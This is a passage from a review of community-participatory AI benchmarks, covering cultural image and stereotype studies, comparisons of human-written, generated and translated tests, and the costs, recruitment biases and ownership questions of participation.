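*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) began as a plan to build a benchmark from a long list of cultural features. Participants in the team's early workshops, particularly experts in cultural studies, warned against a universal checklist, and the team dropped the plan. Instead, groups from eight countries rated and discussed 312 AI-generated images of their own countries. Each group had three or four people, including a member of the research team.

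The Swiss and Ugandan groups reacted very differently to stereotypes. The Swiss group considered every image of Switzerland stereotyped but none demeaning, because the images matched the idealised picture the country promotes to tourists. The Ugandan group found 60% of its images demeaning. Even images of Kampala, the capital, showed rural scenes and poor people, and one participant feared that such pictures would put tourists off. Both groups were thinking partly about their country's reputation, so their ratings do not measure accuracy alone.

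Participants in the Pakistani workshop debated how AI images should portray their country. One asked whether they wanted AI to show "very clean" cities without electricity poles. Another said that ambassadors would want a whitewashed Pakistan, but "we want to have stray cats" and the poles. They also disagreed about women's clothes. One thought that images should show the traditional dress most women wear, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society".

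Both preferences are reasonable for some purposes. A tourist board may want a flattering image, but a history textbook should not use one that misleads. Benchmark makers can state the purpose of each item and score factual accuracy separately from how people want to appear. Communities have a strong claim to decide how they want to appear, but they cannot decide whether a statement is true. Several STELA participants similarly insisted that a chatbot should never sacrifice facts for politeness. Bergman and colleagues add that a community's rules may conflict with human rights, in which case experts may need to overrule them.

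Disagreement within groups was common too. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops disagreed about a third of the images, with the share ranging from 13% for the racing boat to 63% for the board game. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement on a scale that works like kappa, and group averages ranged from 0.53 for the Pakistani group to −0.06 for the Nigerian one. Even Switzerland's 0.29 overstates agreement, because it includes two questions that everyone answered identically for every image. The average for the other five questions was about 0.01.

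With so few raters, these figures are very uncertain. High agreement may also show only that a group is uniform. The Pakistani and Irish groups, which agreed relatively well, were all women of similar ages. In the Swiss group, only the German speaker objected to images of Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen. A group of only French speakers would have agreed more and missed the mistake.

### Averaging, separate reporting and deliberation

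Averaging is the simplest way to deal with disagreement and gives each model a single score, but it can hide who objected. Three raters gave one image of a person in Nigeria satisfaction scores of 4, 2 and 5 out of 5, for an average of 3.7. The 2 came from the only woman, who was also the only rater still living in Nigeria. Only she found the image demeaning, so a majority vote would have labelled it not demeaning.

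Leaving disputed criteria out of a rubric has a similar effect. Johnson and colleagues omitted red tape from the guide cane rubric because participants disagreed about it. A model that put red tape on every cane could still get full marks, even though the tape has a particular meaning for deafblind people. The researchers acknowledge that keeping only agreed criteria risks reproducing the dominant view.

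Reporting results separately for each group would preserve such differences. A developer could see that an image model satisfies Swiss users but offends Ugandan ones. However, there would no longer be a single ranking of models, and someone would have to decide which groups to report. Separate results would also require many more raters. The Nigerian woman's objection might reflect her sex, where she lives or her personal taste, and one person's ratings cannot show which. Splitting each country by age, sex, language and residence would leave most groups with one rater or none.

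Deliberation can reveal why people disagree and sometimes resolve the disagreement. Qadri and colleagues found that discussion filled gaps in people's knowledge and changed some of their views about what an image should show. A Sri Lankan participant thought a group would notice more than an individual, even one with written guidelines. However, once people have talked, their ratings are no longer independent, and a confident speaker may sway the rest. Deliberation is also too slow to repeat for every new model.

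For most benchmarks, it seems best to find the criteria through discussion, then have people rate answers privately, and report separate results where groups clearly differ. It also helps to collect private ratings before the discussion. STELA's participants rated each conversation before and after talking about it, so researchers could see whose views had changed, but not whether those people had been persuaded or had just given in.

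## What happens when the two approaches are compared directly?

Suppose a language model and a group of local writers each produced 800 health questions for Kannada speakers. To find out which set better captured those speakers' needs, researchers would want evidence that neither side had used, such as the logs of a Kannada health chatbot or follow-up calls to its users. If they instead treated the local writers' questions as the list of real needs, the comparison would be circular, and the writers' benchmark would be bound to win.

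No published study seems to have compared two benchmarks for the same population and domain against such a record. Most studies compare two sets of material only with each other, such as community and GPT-4o rubrics for braille notetakers. These studies can show how the approaches differ, but usually not which is closer to what users need.

### Three measures

With an independent record, researchers could measure three things:

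- coverage: the share of recorded needs that at least one item tests;
- match: how closely the weight a benchmark gives each need follows how common that need is;
- prediction: whether the models that rank highest on the benchmark also help users most often.

One way to calculate match is to add up the differences between each topic's share of real use and its share of the test, then halve the total. Halving avoids counting each misplaced question twice, once in the topic with too many questions and once in the topic with too few. The figures in this example are invented.

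| Topic | Real questions | Lopsided test | Even test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Chronic illness | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Children's health | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Injuries | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The lopsided test differs from real use by 30, 10, 10 and 30 percentage points across the four topics. These differences add up to 80, and half of that is 40, so 40% of the test's questions would have to move to another topic to match real use. The even test, which spreads its questions equally as Samiksha does, differs by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, so only 20% of its questions would have to move. Both tests have full coverage because they include every topic.

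A test whose mix of topics differs from real use can rank models in the wrong order. For example, one model might answer 80% of pregnancy questions well, 70% of those on chronic illness, 50% of those on children's health and 40% of those on injuries, while a second has the same four figures in the opposite order. In real use, the first model would answer 67% of questions well and the second 53%. The lopsided test would score the first at 53% and the second at 67%, and the even test would score both at 60%.

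If a benchmark's mix of topics differs from what users ask about, a developer who knows the real shares can correct for this by reweighting the topic scores. Poor coverage is harder to fix, because no weighting can supply a score for a topic that the test leaves out. A topic's importance also depends on more than how often people ask about it. People may rarely ask about snakebite, but a bad answer could kill someone, so a health benchmark might reasonably give it more weight than its share of questions.

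*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* used a language model to sort real user requests from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, 10,000 in each of six languages. Writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of requests in every language. About 66% of the multilingual benchmarks in the same survey tested tasks such as classification and multiple choice, and only 23% tested text generation. The two sets of categories differ too much to calculate the mismatch exactly, but the benchmarks clearly match real use poorly.

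The survey's conclusion that users in different countries have similar interests seems to count against the claim that needs differ between groups, but the survey's categories are too broad to settle the matter. Requests for a Korean email to a superior and for an American cover letter would both count as writing, although a good answer to one would follow conventions that don't apply to the other. Another limitation, reported in the survey, is that people use both sites largely for research, so their requests may not resemble the general population's.

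### An open survey of stereotypes in India

One of the clearest comparisons of coverage concerns stereotypes, which researchers collect to test whether models repeat them. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares an open survey in India with two earlier datasets from overlapping teams. For one, researchers paired a list of identities with a list of attributes and asked local annotators which pairs were stereotypes. For the other, a language model proposed the pairs and people checked them. In both cases, the annotators could reject proposed stereotypes but could not add their own.

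For the new dataset, SPICE, students at public universities in four parts of India wrote down 5 to 15 stereotypes they knew of. The team chose these universities because they reserve places for disadvantaged groups, and surveyed both city and suburban campuses. The 655 valid responses produced more than 2,000 stereotypes, which covered about 500 identity terms beyond the 27 in the earlier datasets, including combinations such as "Muslim women" and "Brahmin women".

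The figure of 500 partly reflects a difference in scope, because the earlier datasets focused on a few kinds of identity, such as region and religion. A fairer comparison uses the 17 identities linked to Indian states that appear in all three datasets. The earlier two together had 33 stereotypes about these identities, and SPICE added more than 140. This is good evidence that people, when allowed to write freely, mention things that researchers' lists and language models leave out. A full comparison would also count the stereotypes in the earlier datasets that the students missed.

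SPICE also records how many people gave each stereotype, which Dev and colleagues call a "loose proxy" for how widespread it is. For example, 24 respondents, all in western India, associated Gujaratis with business. Some entries have much less support, such as the association of the Mangala caste with barbers, which came from two respondents at a suburban campus in the south. The counts are a poor guide to match because 92.5% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, everyone answered in English, and a stereotype that many people know may seldom appear in a chatbot's answers.

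Dev and colleagues then tested four language models from 2019 and 2020, which predate modern chatbots. The models read pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake", and decided whether the second followed from the first. It never does, so a "yes" suggests a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for regional stereotypes.

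| Model | Earlier datasets | With SPICE added |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| ELECTRA | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| XLNet | 7.5% | 16.0% |
| RoBERTa | 6.2% | 10.7% |

Better coverage changed the ranking as well as the scores. BART looked the most biased of the four models on the earlier datasets but the third most biased once SPICE was included. A developer choosing between them could therefore have chosen differently.

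It is much less clear whether the new ranking would predict harm to users. Oh and colleagues cite research in which simple "trick tests" of gender bias did not predict how models behaved in realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories or English lessons. Bias in one realistic task did not predict bias in another either. The sentences about buying a cake are a similar test, so they may have the same weakness. SPICE therefore supports the case for community participation on coverage, but it provides little evidence on match and none on prediction.

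### Photographs, web images and generated images

*Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of collecting images of Southeast Asian culture for the SEA-VL dataset. Volunteers submitted photographs they had taken, with captions in English and their own language. A program searched existing collections of web images for ones that resembled known pictures of the region. Four image models generated pictures of local dishes, landmarks and traditions.

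| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' photographs | 85 days for about 10,000 images | At least 89% culturally relevant |
| Filtered web images | 4 days | About 85% culturally relevant |
| Generated images | Not reported | Below 1.5 out of 3 for correctness |

The gap between 89% and 85% is too small to show much about quality, particularly as the team obtained the two figures differently. Validators rated the volunteers' photographs during quality control, while people checked small samples of the web images by hand. The score for generated images measures correctness rather than relevance, so it isn't directly comparable with either figure. It is still very low compared with the score for real photographs, which got nearly full marks on the same scale.

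The four image models date from early 2025 or before, and all were available to download. Their scores do not show how well the leading image models of late 2026 would perform.

The filter's coverage is probably weaker than the 85% figure suggests. It kept only about one web image in a thousand, choosing those most similar to pictures in two earlier datasets. It would easily accept a familiar temple or noodle dish, but would probably reject a local custom that looked nothing like the earlier pictures. Volunteers could photograph anything they thought relevant, but they had to be there to take the picture. Their submissions came disproportionately from Indonesia and Singapore, with far fewer from Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia.

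Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend filtered web images for large training sets and crowdsourcing for difficult test sets. That seems sensible, because a few wrong images matter less among a million training examples than among a few hundred test items. But the study compares ways of obtaining relevant images, and nobody recorded what people in the region wanted an AI system to do with them, so it cannot measure match or prediction.

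### Generated and human-written questions

The closest comparison of human-written and model-written cultural test questions comes from Indonesia. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) had native speakers and GPT-4 Turbo write multiple-choice questions about the same 750 concepts, which covered food, places, culture, history and activities. Both wrote questions in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language with about 34 million speakers.

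Other models generally scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on the human ones, probably because the generated questions were more general. Given the word for crackers, native speakers could write a question about a particular local kind, *kerupuk rambak*, while GPT-4 Turbo generated one about the main ingredient of crackers. The human questions also contained 8,596 different words or word parts, compared with 6,677 in the generated ones, partly because the human set was about a third larger.

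Adapting English questions narrowed the content further. When GPT-4 Turbo replaced concepts that were foreign to Indonesia, it chose the Komodo dragon disproportionately often, for example as a substitute for the beaver. Many of the Sundanese questions also had language errors. Only 51% of those it wrote from scratch were error-free, as were only 15% of the adapted ones, which were machine-translated from Indonesian.

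This experiment dates from late 2023, and newer models would probably write more specific questions with fewer errors. The gap between scores on human-written and generated questions also tended to be smaller for stronger models. More importantly, the researchers chose the concepts for both sets of questions. The comparison therefore shows what local writers add once a topic has been chosen, but not whether they would have chosen better topics. Oh and colleagues expect outsiders to have the most trouble with that choice.

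If generated questions were merely easier, they might still rank models correctly. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, using GPT-4 Turbo's versions of two English reading tests, DROP and CondaQA. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. Each group in it asks one question about four slightly different passages, and a model must answer all four correctly to get the group right. The table shows how many groups each model got right.

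| Model | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |

Llama came first on the human-written questions and last on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. The percentages suggest that each version had only about 43 groups, so chance could explain some of the changes. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions by the main score, although all scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated one.

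The same study casts doubt on the usual way of checking generated items. Sixteen language-technology researchers compared human-written and generated material without knowing which was which, and often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely. Questions can therefore pass a check like CultureSynth's and still produce different model rankings from human-written ones.

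Results are better when a model writes questions from a document and researchers average over many tests. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write new questions about passages from existing question-answering datasets, then compared results on these with results on the original human questions. Between the two sets of questions, model rankings had a correlation of 0.91 and accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.74.

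Two features of the method probably raised these figures. A language model had rewritten most of the human questions and supplied the wrong answer options, so the two sets were more alike than their origins suggest. Both sets also used the same passages, so their topics did not differ. The result supports using a model to write more questions about a good source, but it does not show which sources to use.

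Agreement can also depend on the task, even within a single dataset. In *MIMDE*, Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) collected written answers from more than 1,000 people to five questions about British public policy and services, such as whether the voting age should change. Language models then wrote artificial answers using points from the human ones. Twenty models had to list the points people made and identify which answers contained each point.

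On the first task, the share of points that models found in the artificial answers correlated at 0.71 with the share they found in the human answers. On the second, the correlation was only 0.13. Part of the reason may be faulty labels, since the researchers assumed without checking that each artificial answer contained the points its prompt had asked for. The artificial answers also contained more points on average than the human ones.

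*RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a similar problem with LLM judges, which assess generated mathematical solutions substantially better than the reasoning of real students. A team that validates its LLM judge only on model-written answers could therefore overestimate how well the judge assesses human writing.

All these studies use the human-written test as the standard. If a trivia test doesn't measure what users need, a generated version could agree with it perfectly and have the same flaw. High agreement means that one test can replace the other, which is a weaker claim than that either test predicts how well a model meets users' needs.

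### Translated and local tests

Translated tests have been easier to compare with local ones because many languages now have both. However, strong models tend to do well on almost any test, so two tests can rank models similarly without measuring the same thing. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate models' general strength from what a translated test adds. They ran 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU and on seven local tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

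They first compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They then predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score on the Belebele reading test in the same language. Finally, they added the model's translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved.

| Local test | Kendall's tau | Did translated MMLU improve the prediction? |
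|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | .89 | Yes |
| Estonian school exams | .88 | Yes |
| Lithuanian part of INCLUDE | .87 | Yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | .85 | Yes |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | .82 | Slightly, but not reliably |
| Estonian part of INCLUDE | .72 | Probably, but not reliably |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | .51 | No clear evidence |

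A tau of .89 means that the two tests put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order. A tau of .51 means they agree on about 75% of pairs. The Danish rankings were similar, but after the team controlled for model size and reading score, translated MMLU explained less than 1% more of the variation in Danish scores, compared with nearly 13% more for the Swedish exams.

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when its subject matter overlaps with the local test's. Medicine and mathematics are much the same in Sweden and the United States, but an American test is unlikely to include questions about Swedish public figures. This is plausible, although the Swedish facts test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the low agreement. The Norwegian quiz is a partial exception because it contains a lot of local culture and still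 agreed well with translated MMLU.

Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order while giving them different scores. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tested 11 models on questions written for 31 languages and on questions translated from English. For some languages, a model's two scores differed by as much as 22 percentage points, yet the ranking of models did not change. A hospital might therefore be able to use the translated questions to choose between two chatbots, but an error of 22 points could mislead it about whether either was good enough for its patients.

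### Whether scores predict success in use

Without a record of outcomes, researchers usually rely on a large set of users' votes. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* reports that in Chinese, scores on the local test CMMLU had a correlation of .68 with votes on Chatbot Arena, higher than scores on translated MMLU. But the correlation was .82 for a machine-translated version of ARC, the American school science test, and .86 for a set of mathematics problems. Across the paper's 30 models, a test's subject therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the test was local.

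Translated tests also matched user ratings fairly well in European languages. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024), the average scores of 17 models on translated tests correlated with their Chatbot Arena ratings at between .60 in Czech and .87 in Polish. These correlations may mostly reflect the models' general strength rather than anything particular to Czech or Polish users.

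*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reduced this problem by comparing only models of similar strength. That left only six versions of three models, so the correlation of −.26 it found between votes and INCLUDE could easily be due to chance and is not good evidence against local exam questions.

The same study found a correlation of .94 between votes and a test with no local knowledge questions. In that test, models translated a passage into other languages and back, and an LLM judge compared the result with the original. The sample was again only six models, but a correlation that high is unlikely to be chance. The result suggests that voters notice how well a model handles their language, which a multiple-choice test about local facts hardly measures.

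A project in the Basque Country comes closer to testing whether benchmarks predict users' preferences within one community. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) invited Basque speakers to write their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. In 14 days, about 1,680 people made 12,890 choices, judging content and language separately. The team also ran the models on standard benchmarks in Basque.

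On the main question, the votes and the benchmarks agreed that training on Basque text helped. It raised benchmark accuracy by up to 12 percentage points and produced large gains in the votes. Most of the models were versions of the same eight-billion-parameter system, so differences in size cannot explain the agreement. Still, the effect was large enough that many kinds of test might have detected it. The voters were mostly graduates with a strong command of Basque, and the team banned some who voted carelessly to win prizes.

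Votes also cannot show whether the preferred answer helped. For a health chatbot, better evidence would include whether users understood the advice, acted on it and got the care they needed. If a user asked about a clinic that demands money, better evidence would be whether their complaint reached someone who could deal with it.

No study seems to have checked a cultural benchmark's scores against outcomes like these. Even the link between ordinary benchmarks and satisfaction has had little direct study. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbots, leaves for future research a comparison across cultures and the question of whether higher benchmark scores improve users' experience. Neither Samiksha nor CCBench-Health has been tested this way, so nobody knows whether the models that rank highest on either one help patients most.

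## What does participation cost, and whom does it leave out?

Samiksha's writers earned Rs 10 (about 12 US cents) per question, and its raters earned Rs 20 per judging task. Hamna and colleagues published these rates but no total. Multiplying the rates by the number of tasks gives a rough cost for a small community-built benchmark.

### What the published rates add up to

| Task | Number | Rate | Cost |
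|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new questions | 810 | Rs 10 | Rs 8,100 |
| Adapting logged questions, which went unscored | 780 | Rs 10 | Rs 7,800 |
| Rating single answers | 2,430 | Rs 20 | Rs 48,600 |
| Comparing pairs of answers | 2,430 | Rs 20 | Rs 48,600 |
| All tasks | | | Rs 113,100 |

The payments in the table came to about $1,300, assuming that one person did each task and a single payment covered all four ratings of an answer. By this estimate, writing the 810 scored questions cost Rs 8,100 and judging the answers cost Rs 97,200.

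The questions only have to be written once, but people have to judge every new model's answers. The number of pairs of models to compare also grows quickly, from 3 with three models to 91 with 14. Having people rate and compare 14 models on all 810 questions would cost about Rs 1.7 million, or $20,000, unless the team compared only some of the pairs.

For SPICE, the survey of stereotypes in India, Dev and colleagues paid Rs 1,000 per respondent. The 655 valid responses cost Rs 655,000, or about $8,000. The team sent out 800 surveys, so the cost could have reached Rs 800,000 if everyone had replied and been paid, even for unusable responses. *DOSA* (2024) describes 95 surveys in 19 Indian states about objects and customs that matter to people's identity. Each participant received a Rs 500 gift voucher, for a total of Rs 47,500.

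Samiksha's questions were cheap partly because the pay was low. A writer earned about Rs 540 for 54 new questions, while a SPICE respondent earned Rs 1,000 for listing as few as five stereotypes. Samiksha paid per task, so a writer who spent five minutes on each question would have earned Rs 120 an hour, or about $1.40. Annotators for *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models match the views of online communities, earned about $15 an hour. Living costs are much lower in India than in many countries, so the gap doesn't show that Samiksha's pay was unfair. But a benchmark shouldn't count as efficient merely because its contributors earned little.

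These totals also leave out most of the work. Karya's coordinators trained and tutored Samiksha's writers and checked everything they wrote. The five health organisations took part in interviews and follow-up conversations without pay, although the team plans to pay such organisations in future. SPICE needed four paid local coordinators, video tutorials in two languages, and a lot of cleaning to merge different spellings and names for the same group.

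### The work behind a contribution

Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe this hidden work in detail in *The Human Labour of Data Work*. They created World Wide Dishes, a dataset on food and its customs for testing language and image models. Planning began in October 2023, and the main month-long campaign for contributions ran in April 2024. By its end, volunteers had described 765 dishes from 106 countries.

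The project relied on "community ambassadors", who came from the regions concerned and mediated between contributors and the organisers. All the organisers also served as ambassadors. Nine of them later wrote or recorded their reflections, and the paper uses these to identify three kinds of labour.

Ambassadors first had to build trust. One had organised free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years and thought this reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them. Another posted repeatedly on social media but got fewer contributions than she had hoped, so she began writing to people individually.

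Ambassadors also made it easier to take part. They pointed out that contributors could read the consent form in their own language and still not understand it, partly because of terms such as "cookies", so the organisers wrote a shorter version. The organisers also designed the website for phones and slow connections, and 62% of contributors used it on a mobile device. An ambassador filled in the form for contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not get online. Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists, so organisers answered questions on their personal phones.

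The third kind of labour was explaining the local context. Before collection began, community members suggested fields for the form, such as the time of day people eat a dish and the utensils they use. The organisers say they would not have thought of some of these. A Cameroonian contributor found little online about certain dishes and had to ask their mother and grandmother. An Egyptian ambassador photographed her family's meals during Ramadan, when people cook dishes they rarely make at other times.

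These reflections are good evidence of what the work involved but weaker evidence of how much difference it made, because the ambassadors were assessing their own contribution and the project was not compared with one that had no ambassadors. The paper doesn't report the total hours they worked, so nobody can add their labour to a budget. Someone still has to explain consent and recruit contributors, and a budget that covers only payments per item leaves this work to volunteers.

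### How many people it takes to find a need

Even a well-run project can miss a need because nobody who has it took part. If participants are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them has a particular need is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of people with the need)ⁿ

Here n is the number of participants. If 5% of people have the need, each participant has a 95% chance of not having it. The chance that all five participants lack it is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that at least one has it.

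| Share of people with the need | Chance of appearing among 5 people | Chance of appearing among 15 people | People required for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 299 |

*Samiksha* had 15 writers but only five per language, so the column for five people applies to a problem specific to Kannada speakers. *DOSA* also had five surveys per state, though some Indian states have more than 100 million people.

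The calculation assumes that researchers choose participants at random and independently, that everyone with the need mentions it, and that one mention is enough to get it into the benchmark. The second assumption is often too optimistic. If only half of those with the need mentioned it, the chance that a need held by 5% would come up among 15 people would fall from 54% to 32%, and researchers would need 119 people to raise it to 95%.

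However, people also know about problems they don't have themselves. Samiksha's writers asked about ageing relatives, newborn babies and a friend's theory about jeans. The health organisations, whose advice shaped the list of topics, had dealt with far more patients than 15 writers could know. A need that is rare among the writers could therefore reach the benchmark through a relative or an organisation. The table is best read as a warning about relying on a small group alone.

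World Wide Dishes shows how coverage can look better than it is. *The World Wide recipe* (2024), the paper that presents the dataset, reports 201 contributors representing 106 countries, an average of fewer than two per country. (The later paper on labour reports "more than 170" people, including ambassadors.) One person supplied all 33 dishes from the Philippines, and four people supplied the 85 from Algeria. Both countries count as covered, but one person cannot show how Filipino food differs between islands, religions or income groups.

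### Who gets asked

Adding writers makes a need more likely to appear only if people who have that need could be recruited. Samiksha's 15 writers were aged 19 to 36, and all regularly used chatbots. Eleven were women, and all but one had a university education. Recruiting more writers in the same way would not have added a 70-year-old describing her own difficulty using a chatbot for the first time. Younger writers can ask about their grandparents' health, but they may not know what their grandparents don't tell them.

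SPICE had over 40 times as many participants, but 92.5% of them were aged 18 to 24. Although their universities reserve places for disadvantaged groups, only 6% of respondents said they belonged to the Scheduled Castes and 4% to the Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for some of India's most disadvantaged communities. These groups made up about 17% and 9% of the population in the 2011 census. Some respondents did not state their caste, so the true gap may be smaller. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was only in English and did not cover north-eastern India.

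*DOSA* restricted participation in a similar way. It used English because many Indians communicate online in the Roman alphabet, and it accepted only people with at least 12 years of schooling and a working knowledge of English. This probably made the survey easier to run. But someone who types Hindi in Roman letters doesn't necessarily know English, and people with little schooling may value different objects and customs.

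Researchers usually decide where to look for participants. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers. AI researchers or practitioners did most of the recruiting, often through organisations and social media, and many projects did not report the details. Projects mostly recruited the people who would use a system or those who produced its data. Some excluded people the system would affect less directly, such as the patients of health workers who would use it. All five interviewees came from the research team's own contacts and none was a community participant, so the study gives only the researchers' side.

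Organisations and ambassadors act as gatekeepers between researchers and a community. Their local knowledge can help. One ambassador noticed that World Wide Dishes had few contributions from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website. A researcher in Oxford might never have noticed the gap. However, the project recruited largely through AI groups and the organisers' friends, so people outside those circles were less likely to hear of it. Because the work was unpaid, some ambassadors were also selective about whom they asked.

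Samiksha's sample of organisations had a different bias. Four of the five had already deployed a chatbot, and each chose its own representative, so the interviews may have missed organisations that had rejected chatbots. The representatives told the researchers that their own views could not replace users' views.

Among those invited, people with free time and an interest in the subject are more likely to accept. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, observe that participation typically excludes the worst-off, including people who have low literacy, lack the time to look for opportunities or are outside the right networks. Paying participants and letting them answer orally would reduce some of these barriers. Researchers can also set recruitment targets by age, education and chatbot use, and report which ones they missed.

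### Pay, credit and ownership

Contributors may want something other than money in return for their work. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), a study of a queer speech dataset, discusses payment and authorship as ways to acknowledge people's work, and notes that preferences may be highly individual. An academic might value authorship more than a small fee, while someone who is not open about their sexuality might not want their name on a paper.

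Hall, Dalal and colleagues wanted to pay contributors but had no funding for it. They told contributors this in advance, thanked them by name if they agreed, and later added two ambassadors to the organising team in recognition of their commitment. They also worried about relying on people's desire to correct Africa's poor representation, because someone who fears that AI will ignore their culture may feel unable to refuse. Better representation in a dataset was an uncertain reward, since the organisers could not make any company use the data.

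*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would record people's contributions and their influence on an AI system, across companies and over time. In principle, a woman whose question exposed a dangerous error in a health chatbot could receive credit when the developer fixed it. Tracing influence would be difficult when hundreds of questions expose the same weakness. The ledger might also reveal who had asked about a sensitive illness, so it would need strong privacy protection.

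Ownership of a benchmark matters most when others can profit from it. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community working on African languages that brought together more than 400 people from over 20 countries. Participants chose their own roles, voted on meeting agendas, and produced 46 translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages. The project shows that a community can build benchmarks on a large scale, but Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use such work to improve their products without supporting the people who made it.

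In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. They refused to share the recordings with companies and required any technology built with the recordings to benefit Māori people directly. This protected their control but prevented outside developers from using the recordings to improve their own Māori speech tools.

Communities can share data on their own conditions instead of opening it fully or withholding it. *Terms of Care* (2026) describes a worksheet that disability communities used to draft data licences. Participants started with a standard open licence, then specified which uses they would allow, in which settings (research or for-profit companies, for example), and whether others could modify the data.

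If a benchmark's questions are public, developers may train on them, which can raise scores without making a model more useful. But outside researchers can't check the quality of questions that are kept secret. A community could publish a sample and keep the rest private, but it would then need people and money to run the test for each new model.

Licences can also exclude the knowledge a project set out to collect. World Wide Dishes was meant to be freely reusable, so its organisers had to delete submitted images whose origin they could not establish. Ambassadors held regular sessions to explain the rules, but the dataset was still smaller and less representative than the team had wanted.

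### When participation covers for decisions already made

Sloane and colleagues write that "participation-washing", or consulting people for show, is familiar from other fields such as urban planning, where some cities require public workshops before they grant a permit, but experts may ignore the results. Birhane and colleagues give an example from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial orders appear to have local authority. They also describe a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "to participate" through "I", "you" and "we", and ends with "they profit".

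These examples show how participation can mislead, but not how often benchmark makers use it this way. One check is to look for decisions that participants changed. In World Wide Dishes, they changed the questions on the form, the consent process and the means of communication. In Samiksha, the organisations influenced the topics and scoring criteria, but did not choose the models tested or decide how developers should respond to the results. Participants changed both projects, but they had more influence in World Wide Dishes.

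*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, argues that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after the goals and datasets are fixed. It recommends involving them when a city commissions or buys a system. For a benchmark, this would mean asking a community whether it wants a test at all, and who would act on the scores.

However, early and deep involvement takes time and effort from communities. Samiksha's organisations were keen to help but had no capacity for more demanding work, such as writing model answers or applying detailed rubrics. A few hour-long conversations suited them better. Critics of shallow consultation sometimes overlook that a small health charity may reasonably prefer to spend its time on patients. Sloane and colleagues accept short consultation if its design suits the context, and they want people to have the chance to consent,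 refuse and receive compensation.

*Participatory AI* (2025), a review of the Scandinavian tradition of involving workers in design, cites an argument that participation will spread only with investment in infrastructure comparable to what allowed commercial AI to grow. This infrastructure could include permanent ambassadors, translators and local review panels. Without them, each new project has to find people and earn their trust again.

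Birhane and colleagues add that the benefits of participation, such as confidence and new skills, are hard to measure, and that participation can look wasteful in a cost-benefit analysis. This is a fair defence of participation's value to the people involved, but it doesn't show that participation makes benchmarks better.

### The limits of participation in general-purpose models

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can shape foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. One reason is that large companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share power. The other is that participation works best in a specific setting, while these models are supposed to work almost anywhere. For example, a teacher can say a lot about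 an AI tutor in her own classroom but would find it much harder to say whether a model should generally prioritize respect over clarity.

A review of several ways of gathering public input found that most only consulted people or let them discuss options set by others. In one project, Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The company then kept the principles with broad agreement and decided how to use them. The sample was far more representative than Samiksha's five organisations, but each organisation probably had more influence over what Samiksha tested than any voter had over the chatbot.

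The review shows that developers had shared little control by early 2024, but not that they never could, so the evidence doesn't support calling the ceiling "inherent". Laws or large customers could change developers' incentives. The difficulty of consulting people about a system with no particular purpose seems more lasting.

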